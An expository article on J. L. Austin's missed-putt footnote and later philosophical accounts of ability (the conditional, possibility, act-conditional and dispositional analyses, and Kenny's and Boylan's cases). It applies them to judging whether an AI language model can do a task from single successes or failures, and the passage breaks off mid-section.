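# Austin's missed putt: what a single success or failure shows about an AI model's capability

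## What is Austin's missed putt, and what does it have to do with testing AI?

Austin's missed putt is an example from the philosophy of ability, which asks what it means to say that someone can do something. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin put it in a footnote to his 1956 lecture *Ifs and Cans*, reprinted in his *Philosophical Papers* (1961). A golfer misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he thinks he could have holed it. Austin thought that if the golfer is right, "I can" does not mean "I shall succeed if I try".

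People who test AI language models (programs that write text or computer code in answer to a prompt) often face the golfer's situation. A model fails at a task that it completes on most other attempts, and the testers must decide whether it lacked the ability or had it and missed. A model may also solve a hard problem once and never again, like a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye. The right conclusion in either case depends partly on statistics and partly on what it means to say that a model "can" do something.

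### The footnote

The golfer means that he could have holed the ball in "conditions as they precisely were", and Austin spends most of the footnote ruling out other readings. The golfer does not mean that he should have holed it if he had tried, since he did try. ("Should" here is the older British first-person form of "would".) Nor does he mean that he would have holed it on a smoother green or in a lighter wind, though that may well be true.

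Austin then considers what a golfer might say before the stroke. A golfer who says "I can hole it this time" is not predicting that he will hole it if he tries. He may try and miss, yet not be convinced that he was unable to do it. Austin adds that further experiments may confirm the golfer's belief that he could have holed it that time. Austin doesn't specify the experiments, but presumably the golfer puts the ball back and holes it repeatedly.

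Austin considers the objection that if the golfer tried his hardest and missed, something must have caused the miss, and that cause made him unable to succeed. He admits that a modern belief in scientific explanation may lead people to accept this. But he replies that the belief does not fit the traditional meaning of "can", which implies that a human ability is "inherently liable not to produce success, on occasion", and for no reason. In a closing parenthesis, he wonders whether bad luck and bad form might sometimes count as reasons.

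This reply is about how people use the words "could have." If it works, it shows that ordinary speakers don't take back "I could have" merely because they missed. A determinist, someone who holds that earlier causes fix everything that happens, can accept that and still say ordinary speakers are mistaken.

### Whom Austin was arguing against

The main text of the lecture deals with two other philosophers, and the putt makes more sense once their views are on the table.

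In *Ethics* (1912), G. E. Moore held that judging whether an act was right requires asking what else the person could have done. He gave the example of a morning walk. He could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning, but he could not have run two miles in five, although he did neither. Moore suggested, without complete conviction, that "I could have" is short for "I could have if I had chosen", and that this can be replaced by "I should have if I had chosen". This seemed to make "could have" compatible with determinism, because a determinist can agree that a different choice would have led to a different act.

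Austin thought the two phrases differ in meaning. "I could have walked a mile if I had chosen" concerns the speaker's powers or opportunities. "I should have walked a mile if I had chosen" is odd English, and if it means anything, it is a boast about carrying out one's decisions. He also denied that the "if" in the first phrase states a condition, and tested this by looking at what a listener may infer. From "If I run, I pant", a listener may infer that if I am not panting, I am not running, but not that I am panting. The inferences are reversed for "I can if I choose", from which a listener may infer that I can, but not that if I cannot, I do not choose to. Austin compared this to "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", where the biscuits are there whether or not anybody wants them.

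P. H. Nowell-Smith, a colleague of Austin's, had more recently offered a related view in a book also called *Ethics* (1954). In his example, a man read *Persuasion* in bed last night. He could have read *Emma*, but he could not have read *Werther*, because he knows no German. Nowell-Smith said that to establish the claim about *Emma*, one must show that the man has managed tasks of similar difficulty often enough to rule out a fluke, and that nothing prevented him on the night, such as the lack of a copy in the house. A careful tester of AI models does something fairly close to this. But Nowell-Smith also claimed that "could have" means "would have if". On this view, the man would have read *Emma* if there had been a copy, if he had not gone blind, and so on, and if he had wanted to read it more than he wanted to do anything else.

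The argument for this starts from something Austin is willing to accept. It is odd to say that Smith has the ability to run a mile, has the opportunity, wants to run it more than he wants anything else, and yet does not run it. Write *p* for the ability, *q* for the opportunity, *r* for the motive and *s* for the action. The oddity then gives:

*p* → ((*q* and *r*) → *s*)

In words, if Smith has the ability, then given opportunity and motive he will run. Defining ability also requires the reverse implication, from ((*q* and *r*) → *s*) to *p*, which the oddity does not establish. Austin adds that *p*, *q* and *r* are interchangeable in the premise, so the same reasoning would prove that "Smith has the opportunity" means "if Smith has the ability and the motive, he will run", which nobody believes.

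His second complaint is about motives. Suppose the man read *Emma* the day before yesterday and reads it again today. That is good evidence that he could have read it yesterday, but poor evidence that he would have, since few people want to read the same novel three days in a row.

None of this refutes a simpler proposal, that "I can do X" means "I shall succeed in doing X, if I try". Someone who tries already has enough motive, so the problem about wanting to reread *Emma* doesn't arise. Austin concedes in a later note that his argument from motives does not settle the matter against "would have if he had tried", and in the main text he grants the proposal some plausibility. The footnote about the putt is attached to the word "plausibility" and begins, "Plausibility, but no more." The golfer is the only case in the lecture that Austin aims directly at the version with "try".

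### The conditional analysis and why people like it

Philosophers now call this proposal the conditional analysis. It says that S is able to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) defines it in nearly the same words and traces the idea back at least to David Hume, who in 1748 described liberty as a power of acting or not acting according to what the will determines.

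This analysis has several strengths. It defines ability without using the notion of ability, as a definition should. It also distinguishes being unable to do something from merely not doing it. A pianist sitting quietly on a train can play scales, because she would play them if she were at a piano and tried. And it gives the right answer in most everyday cases. An ordinary adult would raise an arm if she tried, but would not clear a house if she tried to jump over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that critics who think the analysis is false must therefore explain why it comes so close to the truth.

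The analysis also appeals to people who run tests because it gives them a way to find out whether someone can do something, which is to have them try it and watch. Taken strictly, this method makes a single attempt decisive. A person who tries was able to do the thing on that occasion if they succeeded, and unable if they failed. The missed putt challenges the conclusion drawn from failure, and philosophers still argue over whether it refutes the analysis.

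### Specific and general ability

Part of that argument depends on the distinction between specific and general abilities. A specific ability is the ability to do something on a particular occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trained tennis player at the service line with a racquet and a ball, when nothing prevents her from serving. A general ability is the ability to do a kind of thing, whether or not there is an opportunity to do it at the moment. The same player still has the general ability to serve when she is miles from any court and has no racquet.

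Austin had something like this in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Langshaw Austin*, he distinguishes in much of his work between general abilities, the opportunities to exercise them, and particular exercises of them. In the lecture, he speaks of an "all-in" sense of "can", in which a person has both the ability and the opportunity, here and now.

Nobody doubts that Austin's golfer has the general ability to hole short putts. He also has a club, a ball and a hole a couple of feet away. His claim is contentious because it is about this one putt.

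People also shift between general and specific ability when they make claims about AI models. "The model can fix bugs in this kind of program" is a claim about general ability, while "the model could have fixed this bug, in the run that we watched fail" is about a specific one. A test always consists of particular runs, but the people who commission it nearly always want to know about the general ability.

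### Why the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. In a step called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. Because every token depends on the ones before it, one different draw near the start can make two answers to the same question quite different.

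Suppose, for example, that a model must write the next digit in a calculation, and it gives the right digit a probability of 90% and one wrong digit the remaining 10%. About one run in ten will go wrong at this point, even though the model and prompt stay the same.

Testers can adjust the spread of the draw with a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to one again. The odds on the right digit were 9 to 1. At *T* = 0.5 they become 81 to 1, or about 98.8%, and at *T* = 2 they fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. As *T* approaches zero, the software always takes the most probable token. This removes nearly all the variation, but it does not always help. If the right digit had started at 40% and the wrong one at 60%, a temperature of zero would make the model fail every time.

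The statisticians Gelman and Vehtari (2019), in *Model building and expansion*, also treat a putt as a random draw. The golfer aims straight at the hole, but many small factors interfere, so the ball's starting angle follows a bell curve around the intended line. From three feet, the ball can start about two degrees off line on either side and still drop. In a fuller version of their model, which also allows for hitting the ball too hard or too softly, professionals' starting angles have a standard deviation of about one degree. On those numbers, about 4% of three-foot putts start too far off line to drop, even though the golfer aimed correctly.

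AI tests differ from Austin's putt in a way that matters for his argument, because a tester can run the same model with the same prompt and settings a thousand times, while the golfer can't repeat his putt exactly. When he puts the ball back, he has already missed once, and the green and his nerves have changed slightly, so his "further experiments" always take place under slightly different conditions.

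The random draw comes from a number generator. A tester who also restores the generator's starting value, called the seed, should get the same output again, apart from rounding differences between machines. It seems more sensible to leave the seed out of the conditions, even though Austin's determinist could include it and argue that the failed run was bound to fail. Users of a model ordinarily neither know nor care about the seed, and claims about what a model can do with a task are hardly ever about one particular seed.

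### Trials and success rates

A trial is one attempt at one task. For a language model, that means one sampled output or, if the model works as an agent that takes a series of actions with tools, one complete run. Testers count this as an attempt whether or not the model *tries* in the sense that the golfer does. The success rate, *p*, is the probability that a single trial of a given task succeeds under stated conditions.

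The words "under stated conditions" matter in that definition. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, defines capability on a task as a probability of success and measures it in three situations: the model gets no help, it gets correct answers to the earlier steps on which the task depends, or it gets corrupted answers to those steps. The same model can have a different success rate in each situation, so "the success rate" on a task is ambiguous unless someone says which situation is meant.

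Some researchers define "capability" in terms of repetition. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes it as a regularity in a model's behavior that becomes meaningful only across many similar test items. This differs greatly from the strict reading of the conditional analysis, on which one attempt is enough.

Even a very good putter is likely to miss at least once in 100 short putts. Suppose he has a 99% chance of holing each putt, independent of the others. His chance of holing all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so he has about a 63% chance of missing at least once.

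The 99% figure is realistic for professionals. Gelman and Vehtari reprint counts of professional putts grouped by distance, and the last column below shows the result of the same arithmetic on those counts.

| Average distance | Putts | Holed | Success rate | Chance of at least one miss in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 ft | 183,020 | 182,899 | 99.93% | 6% |
| 1.93 ft | 169,503 | 168,594 | 99.46% | 42% |
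| 2.92 ft | 113,094 | 108,953 | 96.34% | 98% |
| 3.93 ft | 73,855 | 64,740 | 87.66% | over 99.9% |

The official statistics fit this pattern. The PGA Tour's *Putting from 4'* gives an average of 93.15% for putts of more than three feet and up to four. For everything from three feet and in, tap-ins of a few inches included, the tour average in the 2024 season was 99.44%, according to Golf Monthly's *How Many 3-Footers Does A PGA Tour Player Miss Per Season?*

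The magazine also gives a real example like Austin's golfer. Rory McIlroy, who had already won four major championships, missed two of his 649 putts from three feet or less in 2024, one of them at the US Open from 2 feet 11 inches. It would be strange to conclude from that miss that he could not hole putts of that length, since he holed the other 647. But Austin's question is whether he could have holed that particular putt, and it is not obvious that the other 647 settle it.

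Perfect records also need careful interpretation. Collin Morikawa had holed all 643 of his putts from three feet and in when Golf Monthly counted. A player whose true rate equaled the tour average would do that about 2.7% of the time, so on a tour with many players, a few perfect records should occur by luck alone. Brill and Wyner (2025), in *Putting Skill as Nearly Indistinguishable from Noise*, found that differences in putting skill between tour professionals are hard to tell from chance.

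A darts player with a 1% chance of hitting the bullseye on any throw also has a 63% chance of hitting it at least once in 100 throws. Someone who saw only the one miss, or only the one hit, could easily mistake the better player for the worse. People judging a claim about what an AI model can do are often in the same position, because they have seen only a single failed or impressive output. So what does a single miss or hit show about ability?

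## Does the missed putt refute "would succeed if it tried"?

The missed putt counts against only half of the conditional analysis, the claim that anyone who is able to do a thing would do it if they tried. Austin's golfer looks like an exception, because he seems able to make the putt but tries and misses. His miss doesn't affect the other half, which says that anyone who would do a thing if they tried is able to do it. Critics attack that half with Keith Lehrer's case of a man who would take a piece of red candy if he tried, but has such a horror of it that he can't try.

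### The argument in steps

1. The golfer tried to hole the putt and missed.
2. If it were true that he would hole it if he tried, then, since he did try, he would have holed it.
3. So it is false that he would hole it if he tried.
4. He was able to hole it.
5. So a person can be able to do a thing even though it is false that they would do it if they tried.

Line 1 comes from the story. Line 2 applies modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B", which would be hard to give up. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's influential theory of conditionals, "he would hole it if he tried" is true if he holes it in the possible world most like ours in which he tries. He did try, so that world is our own, where he missed. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, point out that anyone who calls the conditional true here must hold that some other world resembles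 ours more than ours resembles itself.

They also give a version of the argument that doesn't need a miss. Jones, a skilled golfer, is about to play an easy shot. It makes sense to say that he is able to make it, though he might miss if he tries. If "able" meant "would if he tried", this would be a contradiction, like saying that he will make it if he tries but might not make it if he tries.

That leaves line 4, whose truth depends on how we read it. In *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, Boylan and Schultheis discuss the sentence "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night", which on one prominent reading implies that Luc lifted it. If we read line 4 that way, it is false simply because the ball stayed out. French has separate forms for the two readings: *il a pu* suggests that he did it, while *il pouvait* leaves this open. Austin's "could have" avoids the problem. In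 *Ifs and Cans*, he observes that the phrase sometimes corresponds to the Latin *potui*, "I was in a position to", and sometimes to *potuissem*, "I should have been in a position to". The golfer means *potui*, that he was in a position to hole the ball, although he missed it.

### Did he lack the ability that time?

A defender of the conditional analysis can agree that the golfer is good at short putts but deny that he was able to hole this one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Don Locke suggested something very like this in 1962. On this reply, the analysis covers only specific ability. The golfer lacked the specific ability at that moment, as the analysis implies, but kept his general ability to hole short putts. When we feel that he could have holed it, we are mistaking the general ability for the specific one.

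Austin seems to have anticipated this, since he insists that he is talking about that putt, in exactly those conditions. Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, reads him this way and contrasts the golfer with the tennis player Rafael Nadal ill in bed. Nadal can serve at over 110 miles an hour, but not today, because he is ill. Nothing comparable stops the golfer. Storrs-Fox cites two philosophers, Berofsky and White, who deny that Austin had the specific ability, and six who agree with Austin.

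The reply also needs an unusually demanding notion of specific ability. The tennis player on the service line had the specific ability to serve because she had a racquet and a ball and nothing prevented her. By that standard the golfer had the specific ability to hole his putt. To deny it, Locke's side must say that a specific ability guarantees success. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, illustrate this commitment with a more everyday case. If you try to pick up a coin and it slips, a defender of the conditional analysis has to say that you were unable to pick it up.

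Saying yes involves no contradiction, but it leaves us with a strange notion of ability. Suppose the golfer plays the same three-foot putt 100 times and holes 99. On Locke's reply, he had the specific ability 99 times and lost it once, although nobody could have detected the loss before he struck the ball. Once he has tried, "he was able to hole it" tells us only that he holed it. The word "able" keeps some independent use for putts he never attempted, but for those he did, it can't explain why the ball went in or help anyone predict the next putt.

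Ordinary speech gives Locke's side more support than Austin admits. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, asks how probable it is that Ludwig can play Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata without a mistake at an audition. If you think he has a 20% chance of succeeding if he tries, the natural answer is 20%. Mandelkern reports that this is his own intuition and that it matches his informal polling. But if "can" referred only to Ludwig's training and the presence of a piano, the answer should be close to either 0 or 100%. People seem to treat the ability as something the performance will reveal, which is how Locke's side treats the putt.

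So people seem to use "can" in both ways. Someone who says before the stroke that there's a 96% chance he can hole the putt is using it in Locke's way, and someone who says afterwards that he could have holed it is using it in Austin's. The conditional analysis may be right about Locke's use, but it was supposed to cover ability in general, so one legitimate use that it gets wrong is enough to refute it.

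### Something must have caused the miss

The objector in Austin's footnote also denies that the golfer could have holed the putt, but on the grounds that every miss has a cause and that a cause of failure takes away the ability to succeed.

Austin's answer, that a human ability is liable to fail on occasion "for no reason", conflicts with the claim that every miss has a cause. If we read it literally, the same green, nerves and muscles could have led to either a holed putt or a miss, while a determinist holds that only one was possible. Austin's point is only about the word "can". So if he is right about the word and determinism is true, the golfer is mistaken, and so is everyone else who has ever said they could have done something they tried and failed to do.

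It would have been safer to deny that a cause of failure takes away the ability. Defenders of the conditional analysis would also have trouble insisting that it does. Moore held that he could have walked a mile that morning even if something caused him not to, so he already accepts that a cause of not doing something need not make a person unable to do it. To treat the putt differently, he would have to add that a cause does remove the ability when it makes a person fail despite trying. But that restates the conditional analysis, which the putt was supposed to test.

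Daniel Dennett and Christopher Taylor accept determinism for the sake of argument and ask what the golfer could sensibly mean by "could have". According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010), they distinguish a narrow reading, which considers only the exact conditions that held, from a broad one, which also considers slightly different conditions. Austin appears to want the narrow reading, but his "further experiments" would be irrelevant to it. Dennett and Taylor conclude that only the broad reading makes sense of those experiments.

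Their own example is a pair of chess programs. Each program follows fixed rules, but a pseudo-random number generator lets it play a different game each time. We learn what the program can do by watching many games. We don't need to suppose that any one game could have gone differently with the same numbers.

The golfer's annoyance also suggests the broad reading. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that if two outcomes can follow from exactly the same conditions, the difference between them can't lie in the person's character or psychology, since those are among the conditions. A golfer who missed for no reason would have nothing to be annoyed with himself about. Presumably he thinks he was careless or hurried the stroke. If so, he is comparing what happened with something slightly different that he might have done, which he can do whether or not determinism is true. On this reading, though,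 "conditions as they precisely were" can't be quite as precise as Austin makes it sound.

### Holing it in some possible world

The broad reading leads naturally to a different analysis, the possibility account. On this account, a person is able to do a thing if there is a possible world in which they do it and which is similar enough to ours in the relevant respects. Philosophers call such worlds accessible. In symbols, with *w* for our world and φ for the action:

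S is able to φ at *w* if and only if S does φ at some world *w′* accessible from *w*

The accessible worlds usually share the person's build, skill and local circumstances. In one of them, the golfer's putter face turns half a degree less and the ball drops. On this account, he could have holed the putt even though he missed, because ability requires success in at least one accessible world, not success whenever he tries.

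The same feature makes the account count far too many things as abilities. Mandelkern describes Susie, an ordinary five-year-old who announces during her parent's game of darts that she is able to hit the bullseye on this throw. Her weak arm and poor aim make a bullseye very unlikely but not impossible, so she hits it in some accessible world, and the possibility account makes her boast clearly true. Hardly anyone would agree with her. We would agree that *it can happen* that she hits the bullseye, and the possibility account seems to capture this claim rather than her claim that she is able to hit it.

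An obvious repair is to count only normal worlds, on the grounds that a bullseye from Susie would be abnormal. Mandelkern and colleagues reply that it would be at least as abnormal for Susie to say "The world is everything that is the case", the opening line of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, yet she can obviously say it because she speaks English.

The account seems even less plausible for language models, which normally give every token a probability above zero. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens before sampling, any text within the length limit is a possible output. A model that produces almost only nonsense would then count as able to prove every theorem with a short enough proof.

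The conditional analysis does better here. Susie plainly would say the sentence if she tried, but it is not plainly true that she would hit the bullseye if she tried. The conditional analysis therefore gives the right answer for the child but not for the golfer, while the other analysis does the reverse.

### Aiming a little differently

Mandelkern and colleagues try to get both cases right with what they call the act conditional analysis:

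S is able to φ if and only if there is some action A, practically available to S, such that S would φ if S tried to do A

The simple conditional analysis considers only what would happen if the golfer tried to hole the ball, while this one also considers the other things he might have tried. In their example, Jones aims to the left of a tree, and a freak gust blows his ball off course. If he had tried to aim to the right, he would have made the shot, so on this analysis he was able to make it. The argument in steps is harmless here because Jones never tried what would have worked. Roderick Chisholm suggested a similar idea in a 1964 article on Austin's *Philosophical Papers*.

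If a gust also spoiled Austin's putt, the analysis gives the answer he wanted. It also works for misses caused by carelessness. Mandelkern and colleagues imagine that the basketball player Stephen Curry misses a shot through lack of focus. They suggest that he tried only to make the shot, and did not try the more exact and demanding action that would have put the ball in, such as releasing it with a particular arc and spin. He could have made the shot because he could have tried that action. The same explanation fits a golfer who is annoyed with himself for missing a putt.

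But suppose the golfer concentrated fully and his hands wobbled. Austin's objector raises this possibility with the words "if I tried my hardest". When Curry knows what to do but misses because he is tired, Mandelkern and colleagues conclude that he was *not* able to make that shot, unless some other available action would have worked. They add that he may still be able to make shots of that kind, if he makes enough of them in normal conditions. They therefore agree with Locke about failures of this sort.

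Some other action might have worked for the wobbling golfer. In Gelman and Vehtari's model, a three-foot putt drops if it starts within about two degrees of the center. Suppose the golfer aimed straight and the ball started 2.5 degrees to the right. If he had aimed one degree to the left and his hands had wobbled the same way, the ball would have started 1.5 degrees to the right and dropped.

But if he had aimed differently, his hands might well have wobbled differently, because the wobble is part of the stroke. A gust of wind, by contrast, doesn't depend on where he aims. If each stroke has a new random error, aiming one degree to the left succeeds about 85% of the time, compared with 96% for aiming straight. So we can say only that he would *probably* have holed the putt if he had aimed to the left, whereas the analysis requires that he *would* have.

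### Does this let in too much?

An analysis that counts people as able to do something if any one of their options would work might make almost anybody able to do almost anything. Mandelkern and colleagues rule out the easiest cases by requiring that trying the action would bring success. Milo, a poor golfer, would probably miss the shot even if he knew about the gust and tried to aim to the right, so, unlike Jones, he doesn't count as able to make it.

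In their example, Lizzie faces 100 buttons and doesn't know which one wins a prize. She has the skill to press any of them, and if she tried to press the winning one, she would win. They think it is not clearly true, in the most natural sense, that she is able to win the prize, and they change the stakes to show why. If 99 of the buttons ignited the fuel of a falling plane and one turned on the autopilot, the crew would rightly be angry with a passenger who said "I can turn it on!" and then had to guess.

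This is the main purpose of the words "practically available". An action typically counts as available only if the person could reasonably choose it as a way of reaching the goal, which requires knowing that it would work. Lizzie doesn't know which button would win the prize, but Jones didn't know that aiming to the right would work either, because he didn't expect the gust. So Mandelkern and colleagues distinguish a subjective reading of "able", based only on what the person knows about the situation, from an objective reading, based on all the relevant facts. Jones could have made the shot only on the objective reading. On that reading Lizzie can win the prize too, and a bystander who knows the answer might well say that she can, since she just has to press number seven.

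The objective reading causes more trouble in Susie's case. She might have thrown a moment later, a little harder, or from a step to the left, and such changes can be combined in thousands of ways. Suppose each combination had an independent one in 1,000 chance of a bullseye, and that there is a fact about how each throw would have gone. With 5,000 combinations, the chance that at least one would have hit is over 99%. So there is almost certainly something she could have tried that would have worked, and the analysis risks implying that she was able to hit the bullseye after all.

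Mandelkern and colleagues can answer that no single one of these throws would *determinately* have hit, meaning that the facts don't settle what would have happened. Susie then doesn't count as able. But if the golfer's wobble is also a matter of chance, no single alternative stroke would determinately have gone in, so he doesn't count as able either. The analysis distinguishes the two when the golfer fails through ignorance or inattention. When he fails by pure chance, they differ only in that his odds are much better, and the analysis ignores odds.

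Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, objects more generally that "practically available" either fails to capture what a person is able to try or provides the whole explanation by itself. In the case of the putt, we explain the golfer's ability to hole the ball by assuming that he was able to aim a little to the left. Nobody doubts that he was, so the objection doesn't show that the analysis is wrong about the putt. It does show that the analysis lacks one attraction of the original, since it relies on the notion it is supposed to define. Mandelkern and colleagues accept this and say they want to clarify the notion, not reduce it to something else.

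### Abilities that fail to show themselves

Other philosophers accept that the putt refutes the conditional analysis and blame the word "would". A fragile glass stuffed with styrofoam packaging wouldn't break if someone struck it, so we can't define "fragile" as "would break if struck". Philosophers say that the packaging *masks* the glass's fragility without removing it. Fragility is a disposition, a standing tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, and the example suggests that dispositions in general don't reduce to simple conditionals.

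Michael Fara proposed in 2008 that abilities are dispositions. On his account, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has the ability to do A in certain circumstances if and only if they are disposed to do A when they try to in those circumstances. Vetter and Jaster give the example of a person who can do handstands but fails to do one on a rocking boat. The person still has the ability. Likewise, the golfer may have been disposed to hole the putt when he tried, even though he missed.

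This explains well how an ability can outlast a failure, but it is less clear that anything masked the ability of Austin's golfer. Packaging and rocking boats interfere from outside. Even drunkenness, which Vetter and Jaster also count as a mask, interferes from outside with the mechanism that produces the handstand. But the wobble in a golfer's hands is part of the mechanism that produces the putt. It seems better to say that some dispositions are imperfect. A match can be disposed to light when struck even if one strike in 30 fails without any mask.

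Mandelkern and colleagues distinguish general from specific ability using a vase in bubble wrap that its owner can't presently remove. They hold that the owner is generally able to break the vase by dropping it, but isn't able to break it right now. If masks work like that, the dispositional account supports only the golfer's general ability, which Locke never questioned, and gives no reason to think the golfer had the specific one.

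Storrs-Fox defends the specific ability more directly, by allowing it to be fallible. He imagines Austin and a professional, Bennett, facing the same short putt. Both are able to hole it there and then, but Bennett's ability is less liable to fail than Austin's. If specific abilities can vary in this way, a miss doesn't show that the golfer lacked the ability to hole the putt. Locke's side can still insist that a specific ability must guarantee success, but then people would have very few specific abilities, since hardly anything we do is certain to succeed.

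The miss may even have been an exercise of the golfer's ability. Heering argues in *Failure and Success in Agency* (2023) that people can exercise an ability and still fail, although many philosophers have assumed that exercising an ability requires success. Much of what we do consists of mistakes. We spill the water we are pouring, drop things and misremember lines. Heering argues that we can understand such mistakes only as subpar exercises of the ability to do the thing properly. On this view, the golfer exercised his ability to hole putts, but did so badly. He must therefore have had the ability when he missed, since nobody can exercise an ability they don't have.

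Locke's side could reply that the golfer was exercising his general ability. Heering's view also doesn't imply that every failure is evidence of ability. When someone who has never held a putter misses from two feet, the ball may take the same path as the golfer's, but the beginner has no ability to exercise badly. We can call the golfer's miss a mistake in Heering's sense only if we already have some other reason to think he can putt, such as the putts he has holed before.

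## Does a lucky success show ability?

A lucky success tests the conditional analysis's claim that anyone who would do something if she tried is able to do it, which the missed putt did not test. Suppose a hopeless darts player tries to hit the bullseye and does. Because she tried and hit it, it is true that she would hit it if she tried, whereas the corresponding claim was false of the golfer, who tried and missed. The conditional analysis therefore implies that she was able to hit it. The possibility account implies the same, provided that the actual world counts as accessible. Yet many people would hesitate to say that she had the ability to hit the bullseye, even on that throw.

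### Kenny's cases

The darts player comes from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who argued in the 1970s that ability is not a kind of possibility. *The existential theory and Kenny's challenges* (Mandelkern, 2024) quotes his examples at length. Kenny's player hits the bull once in a lifetime and can't repeat it. Kenny also says that he can't spell "seize". He never remembers whether it is an exception to the rule about "i" before "e", so he guesses, and is right half the time. Kenny thinks that whenever he guesses right, he spells the word correctly even though he can't spell it.

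Both examples are aimed at the principle that whoever does a thing is able to do it. With ◇ for "is able to", it reads:

A → ◇A

His example of the cards has a different target. Given a pack of cards, Kenny can pick out on request a card that is either red or black, since every card is one or the other. But if he can't see the faces, he can't pick out a red card on request, and he can't pick out a black one on request either. If that is right, the following principle is false of ability:

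◇(A or B) → (◇A or ◇B)

The card example is the more serious problem for the possibility account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a defender can give up A → ◇A by adopting a weaker logic of possibility, but even the weakest standard logic contains the principle about "or". If Kenny picks a red or black card in some accessible world, the card in that world is either red or black. So he picks a red card in some accessible world or a black card in some accessible world, and the account implies that he is able to do at least one of these things.

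Kenny seems to be talking about a general ability to hit bullseyes when he says that the darts player can't repeat the performance, and nobody thinks that one hit proves a general ability. The "seize" example concerns specific ability, because it is about each separate occasion. The dispute is therefore over whether the darts player was able to hit the bullseye on the one throw that hit it.

### Why the two principles conflict

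According to the success principle, anyone who tries to do something and does it was able to do it. According to the control condition, a person is able to do something only if doing it is under their control. Suppose that Susie, the five-year-old who boasted about her next throw, throws a dart, trying for a bullseye, and gets one by pure luck. The success principle implies that she was able to hit the bullseye on that throw, which contradicts the control condition.

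The two would be compatible if the control condition required very little control, but the condition would then rule out almost nothing. Susie would meet it because she can choose whether to try, which gives her more control over hitting the bullseye than over whether it rained yesterday. The condition's defenders mean a stronger kind of control, which Susie lacks.

One reason to accept the success principle is that it sounds contradictory to say "Susie might try to hit the bullseye and succeed, but she can't hit it." Austin accepted something like the principle. Boylan's *Does Success Entail Ability?* quotes Austin's remark that, in ordinary English, if a man does a thing, it follows merely from this that he is able to do it.

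The best case for requiring control is a version of Kenny's card example. Alice is about to draw a card without seeing it, and she needs either a heart or a club to win. She is therefore trying to draw a red card and trying to draw a black one. She is bound to succeed at one, so by the success principle she is able to draw a red card or able to draw a black card. Before the draw, though, neither "Alice can draw a red card" nor "Alice can draw a black card" seems right.

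Boylan has a similar example about a bad darts player who never misses the board but often hits the bottom half when he aims for the top, and the top half when he aims for the bottom. He will certainly hit one half, but on this throw he seems neither able to hit the top nor able to hit the bottom. If we divide the board into a million tiny regions, he will certainly hit one of those too, but we wouldn't believe him if he said there was a particular one he could hit. This example counts only against the stronger principle that anyone who does a thing was able to do it, whether or not they tried. When the player aims for the top and hits the bottom, he hasn't done anything he was trying to do. The example of Alice's card doesn't have this limitation, because she is trying for both colors.

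The philosopher Melissa Fusco includes control in the meaning of "able". On her account, a person is able to do something if events could still unfold so that their own powers guarantee it. This explains why Susie isn't able to hit the bullseye, but it seems to make "she can't hit it, but she might" perfectly acceptable.

### Boylan's surfer

Boylan tries to explain why both principles are attractive with the example of a stranger who dashes into the sea with a surfboard as a great wave rises. He may be a great surfer or a fool. If he says beforehand that he can surf the wave, he is making a strong claim, roughly that riding it is within his control, and we may well doubt it. But if he rides it to shore, we have to admit that he was able to surf it.

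Boylan's solution is that a claim about ability can be neither true nor false while the outcome is still open. "She can hit the bullseye on this throw" is true if some action available to the player guarantees that she will hit it, as with an expert whose shot never fails. It is false if every available action guarantees that she will miss, as with someone so bad that all her throws miss the board. None of Susie's throws is certain to hit the bullseye, but some might, so the claim that she can hit it is indeterminate.

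The success principle then fails, but narrowly. Even if Susie's next throw will hit the bullseye, "she can hit it" is neither true nor false before she throws. "She can't hit it" would be true only if every action open to her settled that she misses, and then "she might hit it" would be false. "She might hit it, but she can't" can therefore never be true, which is why it sounds wrong. Once the dart is in the bullseye, the outcome is settled, and it becomes true that she was able to hit it.

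Mandelkern instead describes this account as saying that a claim about ability *presupposes* control without asserting it. A presupposition is what a sentence and its denial both take for granted. For example, "Liam will miss another rent payment" and "Liam won't miss another rent payment" both presuppose that he has missed one before. Likewise, "Susie can hit it" and "Susie can't hit it" would both presuppose that hitting the bullseye is under her control, so neither would be proper to say about her. Boylan himself calls such claims "indeterminate", and he offers presupposition as only one possible explanation of the indeterminacy.

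Some independent evidence suggests that claims like these can fall between true and false. In *Ability Modals and Homogeneity*, Kendrick (2025) considers Bob, who hits the bullseye one time in ten. Many speakers are reluctant to say that he is able to hit it, and equally reluctant to say that he is unable to. Kendrick compares this to hearing "The professors went to lunch" when only half of them went. People tend to reply "Well, some of them did" instead of calling the sentence true or false. But one of Kendrick's reviewers found it perfectly acceptable to say that Bob is able to hit the bullseye.

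Kendrick gives less weight to what we say after a fluke. "Was able to" often means "managed to", as in "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night". If it means that here, then when we admit that the surfer was able to ride the wave, we admit only that he rode it.

### The chance that Susie can hit it

Mandelkern once had some sympathy with the control condition. In *Agentive Modals*, he and his colleagues wrote that "John can go swimming this evening" means that swimming is, in a certain sense, within John's control. He now rejects the condition because of how people answer questions about probability.

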